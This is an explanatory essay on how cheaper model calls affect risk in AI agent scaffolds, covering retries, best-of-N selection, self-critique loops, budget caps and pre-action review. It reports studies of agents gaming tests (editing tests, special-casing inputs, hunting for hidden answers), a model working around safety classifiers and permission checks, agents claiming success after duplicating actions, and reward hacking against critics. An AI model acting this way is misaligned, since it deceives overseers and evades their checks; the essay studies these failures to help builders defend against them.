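The aggregate-risk formula assumes that calls are independent, and sometimes they nearly are. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in the two steps of a security agent. On one kind of network attack, the correlation was between −0.04 and 0.05 for all four models. But a result from two steps is weak evidence about hundreds of steps with a shared history.

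Harmful actions in different calls may share a cause. When Anthropic investigated several real security incidents involving its models, it found that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and had pursued tasks recklessly. An agent that mistakes the real internet for a test environment is likely to carry that belief into many later calls.

Anthropic's system card also reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions from actual use inside the company, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, or started sub-agents with permission checks turned off. It did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Suppose the rate were exactly 0.01% and each completion were one call. Independent events would then affect 0.2% of 20-call runs and 18% of 2,000-call runs. If the events came in groups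 of 50 within a run, they would affect only 0.4% of 2,000-call runs.

Whether harmful actions do less damage when they cluster in a few runs depends on the action. A run can delete its database only once, so 50 attempts in one run do less harm than one attempt in each of 50 runs, but 50 wrong refunds cost the same whether they happen in one run or in 50.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) proposes measuring how often unsafe behaviour starts separately from how often an agent continues it. To measure continuation, the researchers give an agent the record of an unsafe run by a modified model and observe whether the agent continues or stops. A model that reliably stops would have shorter episodes of harm, but not necessarily fewer.

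Whether the risks of separate calls are independent matters most when a builder tests short runs and then allows long ones. Suppose 1,000 runs of 20 calls each cause no harm. Then probably fewer than 0.3% of such runs are harmful. If every call carries its own independent risk, the same test result is consistent with harm in up to 26% of runs with 2,000 calls. The limit stays at 0.3% if the risk depends only on the task, such as whether a folder holds the only copy of some passwords, and the agent makes the mistake either early or not at all.

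Deciding between these cases requires a record of when harm occurs within a run. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the statistical methods already exist. Two studies have estimated hazards step by step from tens of thousands of agents' runs, though only for one event, an agent claiming a reward when waiting would have earned more. But most safety evaluations do not show how the risk builds up from one attempt to the next.

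## Retrying and choosing the best of many attempts

In the 2,000-call repair, the shop's scaffold restarts any run whose repair fails the tests, then picks one repair from those that pass. Cheap calls let a builder restart many more runs and choose from many more repairs. But every extra attempt is another chance to produce an incorrect repair that passes the tests.

### Retrying until a check passes

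Suppose each attempt has probability p of producing a right repair, which passes the tests, and probability f of producing a wrong one that passes anyway. If the scaffold retries until something passes, the repair it accepts is right with probability

p / (p + f).

Retrying makes it more likely that some repair passes, but it doesn't make a passing repair more likely to be right, because the formula doesn't include the number of attempts. For a fault where p is 2% and f is 4%, two thirds of accepted repairs are wrong, however many attempts it takes to get one that passes.

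Across many faults, the share of wrong repairs rises with the number of attempts, because the easy faults pass early and leave only hard ones for later attempts. In the invented example below, half the faults are easy (p = 80%, f = 1%) and half are hard (p = 2%, f = 4%). The figures are per 100 faults, and the last column adds 1 for each right repair and subtracts 4 for each wrong one.

| Attempts allowed | Right repairs | Wrong repairs accepted | Nothing accepted | Net value |
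|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 2.5 | 56.5 | 31 |
| 2 | 49.5 | 4.5 | 46 | 32 |
| 10 | 57 | 16 | 27 | −7 |
| 100 | 66 | 34 | 0.1 | −70 |

Two attempts are best here, even if calls are free, because going from two to 100 produces a third more correct repairs but more than seven times as many wrong ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on short programming problems. They let models retry until their code passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on it. Weaker models more often wrote code that passed the first set and failed the second. Many of them could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because their passing code was right less often than GPT-4o's first answer. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit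 of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, and it fell to zero when the harm was set high enough.

The problems were simple, the models are now old, and much of the effect came from problems with poor tests. Better models and better tests make f smaller, which raises the best number of attempts. The ceiling remains unless f is zero, and f is nearly zero when a proof checker verifies the attempts.

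The other common way to use a verifier is best-of-N selection, which produces N attempts and keeps the one that a verifier or scoring model ranks highest. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the accuracy of both methods on a given problem depends on the verifier's ROC curve. This curve plots the share of right answers the verifier accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, as its threshold moves from strict to lenient. For the same amount of computation, retrying until acceptance did better than best-of-N. A verifier's average accuracy is a poor predictor of how well either method will work. With many attempts, best-of-N depends only on the highest scores, so it will do badly if the verifier is usually right but gives a few wrong answers its very top scores.

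### Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

In the example above, wrong repairs pass by luck. An agent that can read the tests can also aim at them.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. No honest solution can pass such tests, so an agent that passes has cheated. The agents had instructions to stop and report faulty tests, and not to edit them. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the software repair tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted one another. Some agents edited the tests anyway. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs, or redefined equality so that every comparison came out true. On short puzzles with one wrong expected result, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

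Retries made cheating somewhat more common. When agents could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure, the average pass rate on the ordinary repairs rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones rose from 33% to 38%. Few real tasks are impossible, so a builder could still benefit overall from allowing retries. But the agents could see the tests for the ordinary repairs too, so some of the three-point gain may come from cheating.

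Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but agents then completed fewer ordinary repairs. Making the tests read-only restored that performance but left the other ways of cheating available. Letting the agent stop and flag the task for a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's from 49% to 12%, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. A scaffold that retries after every failure doesn't give the agent this option.

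More recent models still look for shortcuts. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find it. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then the internal files of the version-control system, then the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. These searches were concentrated on the hardest problems, where a scaffold that retries until success also makes the most attempts. Gui attributes the habit to training in environments that did leak answers.

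Search over many attempts has a similar weakness. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents' programs passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on held-back tests varied widely. Some scaffolds used tree search, which develops new attempts from the most promising earlier ones. Tree search sometimes found a better design, but it also sometimes chose a fragile program because it did well on the visible tests.

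Builders can make a check harder to cheat. The scaffold in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) runs the agent's code under a restricted account that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the file that holds the score. One task is to lay out web pages. A program that always gave the most common value for one property would get that property right for most elements, so the verifier gives credit for an element only if every value is correct. Before using the verifiers, the developers also tried to fool them with fake solutions.

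*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that no fixed check will stay reliable for long, because tests and scoring models only approximate what people want, and reliable checking has become harder than writing the code. The paper is about training, which optimizes against a check much more strongly than a few retries do. Still, a builder who can afford more calls could spend that money on the check. One option is to hold back a second set of tests and run it once, on the repair the scaffold has already chosen. If the scaffold retries whenever a repair fails the second set, that set becomes part of the check that the retries optimize against.

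### Safety hacking

If a builder adds a safety filter before the ranking, the ranking can still favor dangerous outputs that the filter misses. Suppose the shop's scaffold discards every repair that a security model flags, then keeps the fastest of the rest. A repair that skips an identity check would be faster than one that performs it, so if the security model misses that repair, the ranking will tend to pick it.

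Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse this combination. Safety hacking, in their definition, is the selection of an output that passes the filter but is in fact unsafe. Their analysis uses two score tails, which give the probability that a single attempt gets past the filter and scores above some level t:

Ψ_A(t) = probability that an attempt is safe, accepted and scores above t

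Ψ_B(t) = probability that an attempt is unsafe, accepted and scores above t.

If at least one unsafe accepted output scores above t and no safe one does, the scaffold is certain to select an unsafe output. With N independent attempts, this gives a lower bound for any t:

P(unsafe selection) ≥ (1 − Ψ_A(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N.

The first term is the chance that no safe accepted output scores above t. The second removes the cases in which no unsafe one does either. The upper bound comes from the opposite case. If some safe output scores above a level s and no unsafe one does, the selection must be safe, so

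P(unsafe selection) ≤ 1 − (1 − Ψ_B(s))^N + (1 − Ψ_A(s) − Ψ_B(s))^N.

Let t be the highest score that any safe output can get, so that Ψ_A(t) is zero, and suppose that 1% of attempts are unsafe, are accepted and score above t. The lower bound is then 1 − 0.99^N, which is 1% for one attempt, about 8% for eight, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. These figures depend on no safe output scoring above t. If another 0.5% of attempts were safe and scored above t, the bound at 100 attempts would fall to 39%.

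Wachi and colleagues prove that if the unsafe tail is heavier in this sense, the probability of selecting an unsafe output approaches 1 as N grows, however few unsafe outputs pass the filter. In the worst case, every unsafe output that passes outranks every safe one. A filter that misses a tenth as many unsafe outputs then lets the scaffold make about ten times as many attempts before it reaches the same risk. After a 13-fold fall in price, all those attempts would cost less than the original number did before.

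In a simulation, 1% of attempts were unsafe outputs that the filter missed. The unsafe outputs were worth less than the safe ones, but the errors in their scores were five times as large. The selected output was unsafe 2.3% of the time with one attempt and 99.96% of the time with 8,192.

The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to sample 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. One model filtered out unsafe answers, a second ranked the rest, and a third judged whether the selected answer was unsafe. With the ranking model Beaver, the rate of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with one attempt to 13.4% with 256. With the same answers and filter but a different ranking model, Skywork, the rate fell to 6.8%.

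At 256 attempts, every answer the filter accepted was unsafe in 1.6% of cases under either ranking model. The difference came from cases in which the filter accepted both safe and unsafe answers and an unsafe one ranked highest, which made up 11.7% of cases under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork. Whether more attempts raise or lower the risk therefore depends on how the ranking model scores the filter's mistakes as well as on the filter's error rate. A builder can measure this by having people or a stronger model judge a sample of the top-ranked answers at several values of N.

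Their remedy is to rank less aggressively. Constrained pessimistic sampling picks at random among the accepted outputs and favours higher scores only up to a limit. If a share κ of accepted outputs is unsafe, a purely random choice is unsafe with probability κ, and the risk under any other selection rule differs from κ by at most

√((C − 1) κ (1 − κ)),

where C measures how strongly the rule concentrates on a few outputs, and equals 1 for random choice. The method keeps C below a fixed limit, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. It can be a loose guarantee, though. If κ is 1% and C is 2, the risk could still be as high as 11%.

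The method also cannot identify or remove unsafe outputs that the filter has accepted. With Skywork at 256 attempts, it selected unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than plain best-of-N did. It protects against a bad ranking model but makes results somewhat worse when the ranking model is good.

The proofs require independent attempts. They cover eight separate runs of a coding agent, if the scaffold treats each run as one candidate, but not tree search or an agent that revises its work in response to scores. Wachi and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that such methods amplify the filter's errors more strongly because they steer towards high scores rather than reaching them by chance.

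### When a retry is a second action

In a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, the scaffold can discard a failed attempt and start again. But if the agent is charging a customer's card on the live system, retrying may charge the customer twice.

An agent often can't tell whether its first attempt worked. When a request to charge a customer times out, the request may have been lost, the charge may have gone through and only the reply been lost, or the request may still be on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and made requests fail in these and other ways. A ledger recorded every action that took effect. Across 25,930 episodes with nine models, the outcome depended mostly on whether the agent could find out what had happened.

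When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six leading models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for two weaker models. When the request was still on its way, the leading models' check found nothing, so they sent the request again and duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered a request twice, they got no error to react to, and 74% of episodes ended with a duplicate.

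More checking cannot solve the second problem, because the agent cannot tell a delayed request from a lost one until the delayed request arrives. An agent that always finishes the job after a lost request must resend it at some point, so it will create a duplicate whenever the original arrives after that. Waiting helps only if the longest possible delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to exactly one action in 99% of episodes. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

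The better remedy is for the service to use identifying keys to recognise and ignore repeated requests. Offering keys for every action, with no other change, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The mismatched keys that Wang and colleagues warned about were rare. In Li's tests on delayed requests, 432 retries reused the original key and none caused a duplicate. In two retries the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. A much more common mistake was sending the first request without any key. This happened before 56 retries, and 68% of those retries caused duplicates. Software outside the model can prevent both mistakes by assigning one key to each intended action and reusing it for every retry.

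Li put a fault into almost every episode, and the episodes without faults produced no duplicates, so ordinary work would produce far fewer. But a builder can't rely on the agent to report duplicates, because in 90% of the episodes with one, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Many programs also make the scaffold retry automatically by default, without involving the model. These retries lowered the share of episodes with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%.

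The agent duplicated about 30% of the actions it could check and 13% of those it had no way to check. The leading models trusted the result of a check, which was sometimes out of date, but when they had no way to check, they usually asked a person who could look up what had happened.

### Runaway loops

A retry loop may go unnoticed until the bill arrives. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents, from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026, in which agents overran their budgets. The largest loss was about $2,150. One user of Anthropic's coding agent spent $235 in four days because the feature that condenses long conversations got stuck in a loop.

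Khan sorted the causes using 110 entries, made up of the 63 incidents and 47 others that were feature requests, acknowledged gaps or borderline cases.

| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs missing or wrongly reported | 22 |
| Growing conversations | 13 |
| Growing stored data | 13 |
| No budget limit in the software | 12 |
| Agents starting or delegating to other agents | 11 |
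| Provider settings silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

The boundaries between these causes are unclear. A second person who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement), though they agreed well on which entries were confirmed incidents.

Khan found the cases by searching projects' public problem reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". The catalogue therefore shows that the problem recurs in many independent projects, but not how often agents overrun their budgets. It leaves out closed products and problems companies kept private. As a partial check, Khan looked at 20 popular projects chosen without those search words, and 12 had reports that seemed to qualify. Khan found no case of anyone stopping an overrun before a user had paid for it, but a search for overruns would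 be unlikely to find such a case.

High prices may have accidentally limited such loops. Suppose a stuck agent makes a call every ten seconds at ten cents each, and the shop's bank sends an alert once spending reaches $100. The alert comes after 1,000 calls, or just under three hours. If the price falls 13-fold, the alert comes after 13,000 calls, or about a day and a half. If one call in ten emails a customer, the agent will have sent 1,300 emails by then instead of 100.

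Nobody seems to have tested this idea by comparing loops before and after a price cut. In Khan's incidents, people noticed the cost after they had incurred it, so price helped them detect loops more than it prevented them. The number of entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but many more people were using agents by then, and Khan does not treat the rise as a trend. A catalogue of expensive loops also can't show what happens when loops become cheap, because the owner of a loop that costs 50 cents may never report it, whatever the agent did while it ran.

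### Caps on calls, spending and retries

Developers can instead limit agents deliberately, by capping steps, turns or spending. Khan compared several such limits on a task that made agents loop, with a spending cap of about half a cent. Scaffolds that limited only the number of steps or turns spent up to 14 times the cap, because calls vary so much in length. Programs that added up the cost after each call stopped one call too late.

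Khan's own program reserves the highest likely cost of each call and blocks the call if the remaining budget can't cover it. It never exceeded the budget in live tests, although by default it reserves four to six times what calls actually cost. The guarantee doesn't cover models that reason before answering, which most agents now use, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't restrict.

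A fault in the scaffold can't bypass limits that the provider enforces. But these limits usually apply to a whole account, so they can't stop one stuck agent without stopping the others, and they don't cover an agent that uses several providers. When agents working in parallel share a budget, several can check the balance at the same moment, each find enough money for its own call, and together overspend. In Khan's test, a simple shared counter allowed overspending in all 30 trials, while a counter that admitted one agent at a time allowed it in none.

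The limit has to be enforced outside the model. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,835 runs of two small open models on short program repairs, with and without a token cap, and with and without telling the model its budget. Telling the model did not help. With the cap in force, a model that was told its budget solved 57.9% of the tasks in the main experiment, while one given an irrelevant sentence of the same length solved 60.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

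The cap lowered the success rate from 73.5% to 53.5% but cut the tokens used per solved task about twelvefold. Without a cap, a quarter of the runs kept going until they hit an emergency limit of 40,000 tokens. The cap allowed only about two attempts, so a looser one would probably have stopped many of those runs while losing fewer completed tasks. The experiment did not measure harm. An agent that reaches the cap halfway through a set of refunds may leave the shop's accounts in a worse state than if it had never started, unless the scaffold records what the agent has done and hands the task to a person.

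A cap also doesn't fix the cause of a loop. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, loops typically came back in another form because the agents still held the false belief that caused them. They estimate that a rule that stops a run when it makes no progress could have applied to 40% of the failures they studied. A restarted run may get stuck in the same place, so the scaffold needs a limit on restarts as well as on steps.

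The unit used to set a limit matters more for safety as prices fall. A spending cap of $10 allows 13 times as many calls after a 13-fold price cut, unless someone lowers the cap. A cap on the number of calls allows no more calls when prices fall, but it counts a call that reads a file the same as one that issues a refund. A limit of ten refunds per run restricts the damage directly, whatever calls cost. With eight runs in parallel, though, the shop could issue 80 wrong refunds unless all the runs count against the same limit.

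## Loops in which a model criticises and revises its own work

A self-critique loop tries to improve a failed attempt instead of discarding it, as a retry does. The model writes a draft, a second call criticises it, a third revises it, and the scaffold repeats the last two steps until a stopping rule applies. In the shop's 2,000-call repair, each run uses ten calls for criticism and revision, enough for five rounds. After a 13-fold price fall, the same money would buy 65 rounds.

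A round can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Suppose it repairs a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability s. If a share a₀ of the first drafts is right, the share that is right after one round is

a₁ = a₀(1 − s) + (1 − a₀)r.

The round helps only if r(1 − a₀) is greater than s × a₀, or in other words if r/s > a₀/(1 − a₀). If r and s stay the same, accuracy after t rounds is

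a_t = a* + (1 − r − s)^t × (a₀ − a*), where a* = r/(r + s).

The fixed point a* is the accuracy at which the loop repairs as many answers as it spoils. It doesn't depend on the first draft, so the same loop can raise a low score and lower a high one. In the invented example below, r is 30%. In the last row, an outside check ends the loop as soon as an answer is correct, so the loop never spoils a correct one.

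| First drafts right | Right answers spoiled per round | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 69% | 75% | 83% | 86% |
| 95% | 5% | 92% | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| 60% | None | 72% | 80% | 93% | 100% |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula and tested it on eight models over five rounds. They measured the two rates in a single round, and the curves predicted from those rates closely matched the results of later rounds. But the tasks were mostly short questions, and the formula treats every wrong answer as equally repairable, so the 100% in the last row is optimistic. More rounds may never repair the software faults that all 30 of Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' coding agents failed to fix.

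The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the repair rate must be more than three times the spoil rate at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. For an agent that gets 99% of its steps right, it must be more than 99 times. A loop that helped an older model can therefore harm a more accurate one unless the spoil rate has also fallen.

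Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models answer questions and then revise their answers with no new information. Llama-3.1-8B, on school mathematics, and Llama-3.1-70B, on yes-or-no reading questions, each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with only 5% for the larger model. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, while the larger model's fell from 89% to 88%, because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. Part of the smaller model's gain may only make up for a poor first attempt, since 17% is very low for this mathematics test, on which GPT-3.5 scored 76% in 2023.

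### Revising without outside evidence

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the early, optimistic reports of self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school mathematics questions rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89% after two, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 76% to 38%. The wrong options on that test often look relevant, and asking the model to look for problems may push it towards one of them.

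Reitich later worked out from GPT-4's totals that the model must have changed between 8 and 17 answers from right to wrong in the first round, since it began with only nine wrong answers and ended the round with eight fewer right ones.

Huang and colleagues also compared methods that used the same number of model responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised one another's answers for two rounds, which took nine responses per question, and scored 83%. A majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88%. For questions with one short answer, a builder making nine calls per question would have done better to use a majority vote.

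Newer models still don't reliably improve by revising their answers. In Zhang's tests, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Models trained to reason had mixed results. On mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 right ones wrong, though a length limit cut off much of its reasoning.

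Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested self-correction in seven models, including several commercial ones. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points of accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. All four spoiled more than about 0.5% of their correct answers when revising, and the other three spoiled fewer. Today's leading models may spoil fewer answers, but because they start from higher accuracy, their spoil rate must also be lower for revision to help.

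Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder for them to find. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model. More of DeepSeek's errors were in how it set up the problem. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors by the third round, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and hardly any after that.

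### The same model, another model, or a test

Models often miss an error in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as the percentage drop in corrections when the error is the model's own. The drop was 41% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% across fourteen open models and reports that adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89%. So the models could usually find the error but did not start checking for it.

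The same thing happens when models judge whether an action is safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and tool use, either straight after producing it or in a new conversation. Models rated a working repair above a failing one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when they rated their repair in the same response. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when asked right after leaking them.

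Letting the models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias appeared when the work was in the model's own turns of the conversation, while telling a model that the work was its own had little effect. A scaffold can therefore avoid much of the bias by sending the work to the same model in a new conversation, which is also cheaper because the call doesn't resend the history. But a new conversation does not remove the errors that all calls to one model share.

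Another model can contribute different knowledge, but also different errors. Reitich had two small models, Mistral and Llama 3.2, solve 500 arithmetic problems and then solve them again after reading each other's work. Mistral's accuracy rose from 35% to 85%, while Llama 3.2's fell from 84% to 67%. In a second experiment, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it worked alone and 100 when it also received material written by Mistral. The second experiment didn't include failing programs, so it didn't test whether the extra material also leads to more repairs.

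In March 2026, Anthropic described how one of its engineers built whole applications using a separate agent to review the work. Agents that graded their own work praised it even when it was plainly mediocre. The separate reviewer was also lenient at first. It would find a real fault, then dismiss it as unimportant and approve the work. The engineer had to revise its instructions several times before its grades were reasonable, but found this much easier than making the writing agent critical of its own work. The reviewer also clicked through the running application as a user would, so it judged more than the code. In one comparison, a game built with planning and reviewing agents worked and one built without them did not, but the working version cost over 20 times as much. This was one engineer's experience rather than a controlled test. With a newer model, the engineer found the reviewer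 worth its cost only on the hardest parts of the work.

Loops work best when the feedback comes from running a program. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, concluded that self-correction works where reliable outside feedback exists, and Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, still regarded it as unreliable without such feedback. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated puzzles into logic programs and revised the programs after a solver ran them. Average accuracy was 55% without revisions and 78% with them, but the system still approved some wrong answers.

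The outside check can be a program rather than another model call. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a program that reads a model's reasoning as it appears and checks each mathematical claim. If a claim is false, the program stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty step, and adds a sentence giving the two values that don't match. It doesn't supply the right answer. Correcting the error immediately prevents the model from building on it.

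A bad test can make a loop worse than no loop, because it sends correct work back for revision. In *ExeCRE* (2026), models wrote their own tests for programming problems, and some of these tests failed correct programs. One rival method using such tests was less accurate than the first drafts in every round. ExeCRE estimates how reliable the code behind each test is and discards the test if the estimate is below 0.95. With that filter, GPT-5.2 kept improving over later rounds.

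### Writing to please the critic

When a loop has no outside measure of success, it relies on the critic's score, and the model writing the drafts may learn to raise that score without improving the work. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because it happens within one conversation, without training.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested self-refinement on 23 personal essays from college applications. One model played both author and judge. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. Three people then graded each version without seeing the other versions, using the same written criteria as the judge.

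With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, and by the last round the human graders thought the essays were getting worse. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

The judge's inflated scores depended on the conversation it shared with the author. A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, with no history, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also became too small to distinguish from chance when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, even though one of them then had more information than before. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same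 way. As with self-attribution bias, the remedy is to use a reviewer that has not seen the conversation.

The experiment used old models and tested a matter of taste, and there seems to be no newer version with human graders. Anthropic's engineer noticed something similar in 2026. The reviewing criteria included the phrase "museum quality", and the agent's web designs began to converge on one look. Scores rose over 5 to 15 rounds and then levelled off, but the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one.

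For safety, the side effects may matter more than the inflated scores. Pan and colleagues describe another team's experiment in which a model rewrote tweets to make them more engaging to simulated readers. The tweets also became more toxic, which the score did not measure. An agent at the shop that revises its emails to customers until a critic rates them as persuasive could promise refunds that the shop doesn't owe.

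*LCO* (2026) tries to prevent this kind of drift in agents. Before each action, a model reads the task and the record so far and judges whether the action is safe. Another call compares several possible actions and picks the safest effective one, or none if all are clearly unsafe. Since both calls read the agent's whole record, they may be prone to the same shared misreadings as the essay judge.

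### Why repeated revision levels off

Even a loop that never spoils anything runs out of improvements. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give a short proof. Let V₀ be the quality of the first draft, B the quality of the best version the agent can reach with the edits available to it, and η_t the average gain in round t. The gains cannot add up to more than the room for improvement:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

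If repeated revision can improve the work only up to a limit, B, the gains from each round must eventually shrink towards zero. Adding more rounds, or more agents with the same abilities, only brings the system to B sooner. The gains can stay large only if B keeps rising, which requires new kinds of edits.

The experiment used 55 software faults from SWE-bench Lite and gave each agent up to four rounds to repair each one. Over the three rounds after the first attempt, the best score so far, measured as the share of tests passed, rose by 16, 7 and 3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet, and by 10, 4 and 3 points for the weaker Claude Haiku. At most 2.9% of rounds made the code worse, but the loop stopped as soon as a repair passed the tests, so it had few chances to break a working repair.

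The shrinking gains fit the proof, but they also have a simpler explanation. Solved faults add nothing to later averages, and the remaining faults are harder to solve. Telling the agent which tests still failed made no detectable difference, but the experiment was much too small to rule out an effect.

The second set of data comes from 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at one company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on, and late changes were typically about half the size of early ones. But 9,395 sessions from programmers working without AI, before the tools existed, show the same pattern. On average, each change was about 77% as large as the one before it in the AI sessions and 86% in the human ones. People also make big changes first and then polish, so the data can't show that a fixed set of edits causes agents to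 slow down.

An agent might escape the limit for a while by rewriting its own scaffold. For example, it could write a script that runs each test in isolation and reuse it in later rounds to check repairs it previously could not test. B would then rise even though the model had not changed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a fixed model still sets a final ceiling, but they have tested neither this nor the claim that rewriting the scaffold raises B. They propose an experiment that keeps the model fixed and adds abilities to the scaffold one at a time.

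Some agents already change their own scaffolds. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey systems that rewrite their prompts, memory, tools or entire scaffold, and note that such changes are usually faster than retraining the model and easier to undo. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite work by Xue and Yang (2026) in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. That process did better than fixed procedures when the model was strong, but worse when the model was of medium strength. Self-rewriting also gives agents more ways to cheat on their tests.

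### Reviewing an action before it happens

A loop can revise a draft any number of times, but it has to review an action, such as issuing a refund, before the agent takes it, because it cannot revise the action afterwards. There is some evidence that reviewing actions first prevents harm.

*RAIL Guard* (2026) tested checks on agents' tool calls, with 1,600 runs under each condition. Without a check, 10.6% of runs led to an unsafe call. Checking only the agent's text lowered this to 8.1%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Checking each call before the scaffold executed it gave a statistically significant reduction, but the result was not clearly different from that of checking the text. The agents completed between 70% and 71% of legitimate tasks with or without a check. In 31 cases the agent revised its plan after a warning, and it never switched to a different unsafe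 call.

A separate guard did the checking in these tests, and self-attribution bias suggests that an agent reviewing its own work would catch less. The effect was also modest. Going from 10.6% to 8.1% removes about a quarter of the unsafe calls, so a builder who then let the agent take a third more risky actions would have about as many unsafe calls as before. Results varied by model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unsafe calls in 2.4% of runs when the guard checked its text and 6.8% when the guard checked each call.

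A correct judgement doesn't help if the agent ignores it. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) examines agents that judge an action unsafe and take it anyway. The scaffold should therefore refuse to execute any call judged unsafe, instead of passing the criticism back to the agent as advice.

### When to stop

A builder can find out whether a loop is worth running by recording, for a sample of tasks, whether the work was right before and after a round. These records give r and s, and the loop is worth running only if r/s exceeds a₀/(1 − a₀), the rule Liu and Meng propose. The sample has to resemble the real work. When Reitich changed the mix of easy and hard arithmetic problems, predictions from the pooled rates were off by 7 points on average, and using separate rates for each level of difficulty cut the average error to 4 points.

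Lowering the spoil rate is often easier than raising the repair rate. When Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything, its spoil rate fell from 2% to zero, and the effect of revision went from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 0.2. Pushing a model to change its answer raises the spoil rate. Zhang compared five ways of asking for a revision, and the more forceful ones spoiled more answers than they repaired.

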